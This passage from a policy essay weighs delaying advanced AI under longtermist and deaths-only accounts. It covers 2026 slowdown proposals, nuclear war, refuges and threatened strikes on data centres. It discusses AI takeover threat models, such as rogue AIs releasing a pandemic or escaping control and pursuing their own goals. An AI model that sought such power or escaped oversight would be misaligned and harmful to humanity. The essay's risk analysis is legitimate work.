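In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that people should probably act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, and whether they give it a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. A longtermist can agree, since nearly everything of value is lost either way. For someone who counts only deaths, though, a takeover expected to kill 90% of people is 3.6 times as bad as one expected to kill 25%.

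Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by longtermism. They argue that both governments would start with the same projects, because AI safety research and pandemic defences are among the best ways to reduce existential risk and also save people alive today cheaply.

They also expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because safety measures make each other less useful. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Paying biologists to do safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone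 would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. A longtermist government would buy many more measures, but most of them would be added after others were already in place, so they would reduce risk by less.

Countries can also share costs. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could afford it. Sharing costs therefore brings the budget justified by cost-benefit analysis still closer to the longtermist one.

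The argument works well for budgets, where a government can fund the best projects on both lists, but less well when protecting the future means withholding something from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures for diseases, a loss that is the main difficulty with delaying advanced AI.

### How long to delay

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Assume, generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. A year's delay then costs 0.76% of humanity, and it saves lives overall if:

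cut in *p* × *D* > 0.0076

With a death share of 0.5, the delay has to make takeover about 1.5 percentage points less likely, for example by lowering the risk from 10% to 8.5%. (Bostrom's timing models put a higher price on short delays, because they assume that 2.5% of people die each year.)

| What counts as a loss | Cut in *p* that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Deaths, if takeover kills 5% of people | 15 points |
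| Deaths, if it kills 25% | 3 points |
| Deaths, if it kills 50% | 1.5 points |
| Deaths, if it kills 90% | 0.84 points |
| Deaths, including survivors who miss the cure for ageing | 0.76 points |
| Deaths and later generations, with *N* = 6 | 0.12 points |
| Deaths and later generations, with *N* = 25 million | 0.0000001 points |

Greenblatt's claim fails for people who count only deaths if they face a close decision about delay. If a year's delay would cut the risk of a takeover by 2 percentage points, they should accept the delay if a takeover would kill 90% of people, but not if it would kill 25%. If the delay would cut the risk by 5 points, they should accept it in both cases.

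The 1.5-point figure is also slightly biased against delay, because it counts ending death from old age as a benefit of aligned AI but leaves out takeover survivors who die of old age. If the AIs in charge wouldn't share a cure, counting those deaths raises the effective death share to almost 1 and halves the required cut.

The last row of the table leaves out other dangers that continue while AI is delayed. It assumes that humanity would otherwise last a billion years, so a year's delay loses almost nothing. On that assumption, longtermists should wait as long as safety research makes any progress at all. Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over a century comes to about 0.03 percentage points a year. If aligned AI would remove that danger, a longtermist should want each year of delay to cut the risk of takeover by at least that much. This condition is far more demanding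 than the one in the table, though 0.03 points is still only a fiftieth of 1.5 points.

The gap greatly affects how long people should wait to launch. Suppose the risk of takeover starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so the first year of waiting removes 1 percentage point. Someone who needs a year's wait to remove at least 1.5 points should launch at once. Someone who counts the cure that survivors would miss should wait about three years, and a longtermist who worries about pandemics should wait more than thirty.

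### The 2026 calls to slow down

AI companies and their employees have spent much of 2026 calling for slower progress. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement does not specify how long any delay should be.

A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed domestic rules to follow up the letter. It says there are many reasons to slow down but focuses on minimising existential risk. On that basis, deaths while people wait for cures hardly matter unless the wait itself adds to existential risk.

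In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. In the same essay, he says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. A two-year slowdown could therefore lead to up to 124 million deaths if it postponed all the cures by two years. If we count only deaths and assume a takeover would kill half of humanity, the slowdown would have to cut the risk of takeover by 3 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. A great reduction would easily achieve that if the risk is 10% or more, but hardly could if the risk is 3%.

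In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and because AI's benefits are so large. He announced short delays instead. Anthropic is postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

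These delays need to achieve very little to be worthwhile, even if only deaths count:

| Delay | Most lives it could cost | Cut in *p* needed, if *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.06 points |
| Six weeks | 7.1 million | 0.17 points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.37 points |

The actual harm from the delay should be much smaller. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to research that would make future models more capable, so it wouldn't directly delay doctors or biologists. Other companies can also carry on as before, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of the delay.

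Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is astonished at how small a slowdown Amodei offers. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would come between the start of full self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

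His complaint doesn't require longtermism. If stopping for two years would prevent much more than 3 points of risk, someone who cares only about the living should want to stop too. The accounts lead to different decisions when the proposed stop is very long. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan by more than two dozen researchers to halt the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train such models to chips that can only run existing ones.

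If a ten-year pause postponed every cure by ten years, about 7.6% of humanity would die as a result. To save as many lives as it lost, the pause would have to cut the risk of takeover by about 15 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%. With a 10% risk, even a pause that removed the danger completely would lose more lives than it saved if it lasted longer than about six and a half years. A longtermist could accept a ten-year pause that cut the risk by well under 1 percentage point.

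The plan might be considerably cheaper than this, because people could keep using existing models for medical research. If the pause postponed only half of the life-saving benefits, the required cut would fall to about 7.6 points. Someone who counts only deaths would still have to believe that ten years of safety work would remove most of a 10% risk. That isn't absurd, but they need to believe it and a longtermist doesn't. (Neither may get the chance to choose, since the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus.)

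In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* stated that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. A count of deaths can't justify this position. Never building superintelligence would mean giving up every cure that depends on it, so anyone who counted only deaths or years of life would prefer a takeover that killed nobody and cured ageing.

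One can defend OpenAI's position by counting later generations, or by giving weight to people's wish to govern themselves. The commitment will be hard to keep, though, because the company will never face an explicit choice between cures and control. Developers will have to decide whether to train a system that will probably stay under control, and "never" doesn't specify how high that probability must be.

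### Fewer deaths or fewer takeovers

Some measures might make a takeover less deadly without making it less likely. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that failed attempts by rogue AIs could kill many people before a takeover succeeds, perhaps through a pandemic. He adds that one could reduce those deaths without stopping the takeover in the long run. Better protective equipment might reduce them.

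If the chance of takeover is 10%, lowering the share of people it would kill from 50% to 40% saves 1% of humanity in expectation, or 82 million people. Someone who counts only deaths should value this as much as cutting the chance of takeover from 10% to 8% with the share killed still at 50%.

A longtermist who gives survivable outcomes a weight of 0.99 would see almost no value in the improvement. Even if it came entirely from making extinction less likely, they would value it about as much as cutting the chance of takeover by 0.015 percentage points, which is about 1/130 of the cut from 10% to 8%. If it came only from saving more people in takeovers that humanity would have survived anyway, it would be worth practically nothing to them, unless the extra survivors had some chance of regaining control.

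Developers might also try to give AI systems a slight concern for human life, so that any system that escaped control would at least spare people. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research notes thought that getting from an AI that kills everyone to one that doesn't is most of the work of alignment, and that getting from there to one that benefits humanity is comparatively trivial. If the commenter is right, the same research would reduce both deaths and takeovers, and the choice of account would matter much less.

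Greenblatt replied that a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely to appear without serious effort. He may be too hopeful, but the commenter's conclusion still doesn't easily follow, because an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on sparing people could still want the rest for itself. Making an AI slightly kind might therefore do little to stop it from taking over.

Sometimes reducing takeovers could even increase deaths. Greenblatt expects that less powerful AIs would have to kill a larger share of people to be sure of winning. Suppose a slowdown means that any AIs that attempt a takeover are weaker, which lowers the chance of success from 10% to 8% but raises the death share from 0.5 to 0.7:

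| | Chance of takeover | Death share | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AIs | 10% | 0.5 | 5% of humanity |
| Weaker AIs | 8% | 0.7 | 5.6% of humanity |

A longtermist sees the expected loss fall by about a fifth, while someone who counts only deaths sees it rise by 49 million people.

Nobody can yet say whether weaker AIs would kill more people. Another commenter agreed that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have good reason to release a deadly virus before people could strike back. Greenblatt answered that AIs could also build up power gradually, and that mass killing early on might only provoke a stronger response. People who want to slow AI development for the sake of people alive today should therefore not assume that every measure that makes takeover harder will also save lives.

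### AI compared with nuclear war

A longtermist can fairly easily rank AI as a greater risk than nuclear war. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century, but only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one, because humanity would very probably recover. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, a hundred times higher.

AI takeover and nuclear war are much closer when compared by expected deaths. If a full-scale nuclear war kills 5/9 of people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, a 5% chance of one has an expected loss of 2.8% of humanity. A 10% chance of an AI takeover that kills half of all people has an expected loss of 5%, which is less than twice as large. If a takeover would kill only a quarter of people, its expected loss is 2.5%, slightly less than that of nuclear war.

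Estimates of nuclear risk also vary widely. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of full-scale war at around 3% per century. They also cite Luisa Rodriguez's average of forecasts, which gives a 0.38% yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32% over a century if it stayed constant. Rodriguez estimates that the famine after such a war would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Her two figures imply an expected loss of about 19% of humanity, almost four times the loss from AI. Some researchers doubt that smoke from burning cities would cause such a severe famine, and Shulman expects fewer deaths than Rodriguez does, though still billions.

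The longtermist ranking could stay the same even with these higher figures. If full-scale war were six times as likely as Ord thinks, but each such war were no more likely to be an existential catastrophe than he thinks, the existential risk from nuclear war would rise only to about 0.6%. A war could also leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes or worsen the values of the societies that shape the future, but these indirect effects would have to be enormous for nuclear war to rank above AI.

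Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. They think this would make little difference, because a cost-benefit government would already have funded the best work on all three. Their budget supports this view, since neither the nuclear nor the AI measures should cost more than $10 billion over a decade. But money is not the only thing governments can run short of. A president who can get only one major concession from China may have to choose between limits on warheads and limits on AI training, and that decision could easily depend on the choice of account.

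### Refuges

The choice of account affects the estimated value of a refuge built to help humanity recover from a catastrophe more than that of almost anything else a government could buy. If a decade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, a refuge for 10,000 people that is certain to work saves ten people in expectation. That is worth $142 million at the Department of Transportation's latest value of a statistical life.

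If the survivors would rebuild, and later generations are given six times the value of the living, preserving those generations is worth as much as saving 49 million people. Even this small weight on the future makes the refuge about five million times more valuable. Counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay would close part of the gap.

However, the argument for refuges depends on the catastrophe being over when people come out. A virus runs out of hosts and a nuclear winter ends, but AI systems that had taken over would still be there. They might find the refuge, and if they let its occupants live, those people would still be under AI rule. A longtermist should therefore value refuges against pandemics and nuclear war much more than refuges against AI. In a takeover, a refuge mostly saves the people inside it, which is the benefit that matters to someone who counts only people alive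 now.

### Risking a war to prevent dangerous AI

A government that believed a rival was about to build an AI system that could take over might threaten to attack the rival's data centres. This could prevent a takeover, but it could also start a war.

In the simplest version of the choice, one option has a 5% chance of killing everyone and the other certainly kills 5% of people. Both lead to 410 million expected deaths, so someone who counts only deaths should be indifferent. A longtermist should prefer the certain deaths, because humanity could recover from losing 5% of its people. If later generations count six times as much as the living, the extinction risk is seven times as bad as the certain deaths. If they count 25 million times as much, the longtermist should accept the certain deaths to avoid an extinction risk of two in a billion.

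The accounts disagree more when the danger is takeover rather than extinction. If only deaths count, a war that kills 5% of people is justified only if it lowers the chance of a takeover that would kill half of humanity by at least 10 percentage points. If the takeover would kill nobody, preventing it could not justify the war, however likely the takeover was. A longtermist who thinks losing control would forfeit almost all of the future's value might still choose the war.

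Real policies would raise the risk of war rather than make it certain. Suppose that enforcing a ban on dangerous AI adds a 2% chance of full-scale nuclear war, in which 5/9 of people die. The expected deaths are about 1.1% of humanity. On the present-generation account, with a death share of 0.5, the ban would have to make takeover 2.2 percentage points less likely to offset them. For a longtermist, the main concern is the chance that the war becomes an existential catastrophe. On Ord's figures, about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would, so the ban would have to make takeover about 0.04 points less likely. The accounts still differ by a factor of more than fifty, but the longtermist no longer has a reason to accept an almost unlimited risk of war for a tiny reduction in the risk from AI.

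Even 0.04 points may be too low. A war might destroy data centres without making anyone wiser about AI, and survivors who rebuilt them could face the same danger again, perhaps with less trust between countries. On a longtermist account, postponing a takeover by thirty years is worth very little if it then happens anyway, though people alive today would still get those years. Controlling the supply of chips could make a ban easier to enforce without attacking anyone, and that is a considerable advantage on every account.

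The calculation also treats killing people as equivalent to failing to save them, which most people don't accept. Once a war began, it would certainly kill people, but the takeover it was meant to prevent might never have happened. Greenblatt's rough forecast is reliable enough for comparing accounts, but not for justifying a war.
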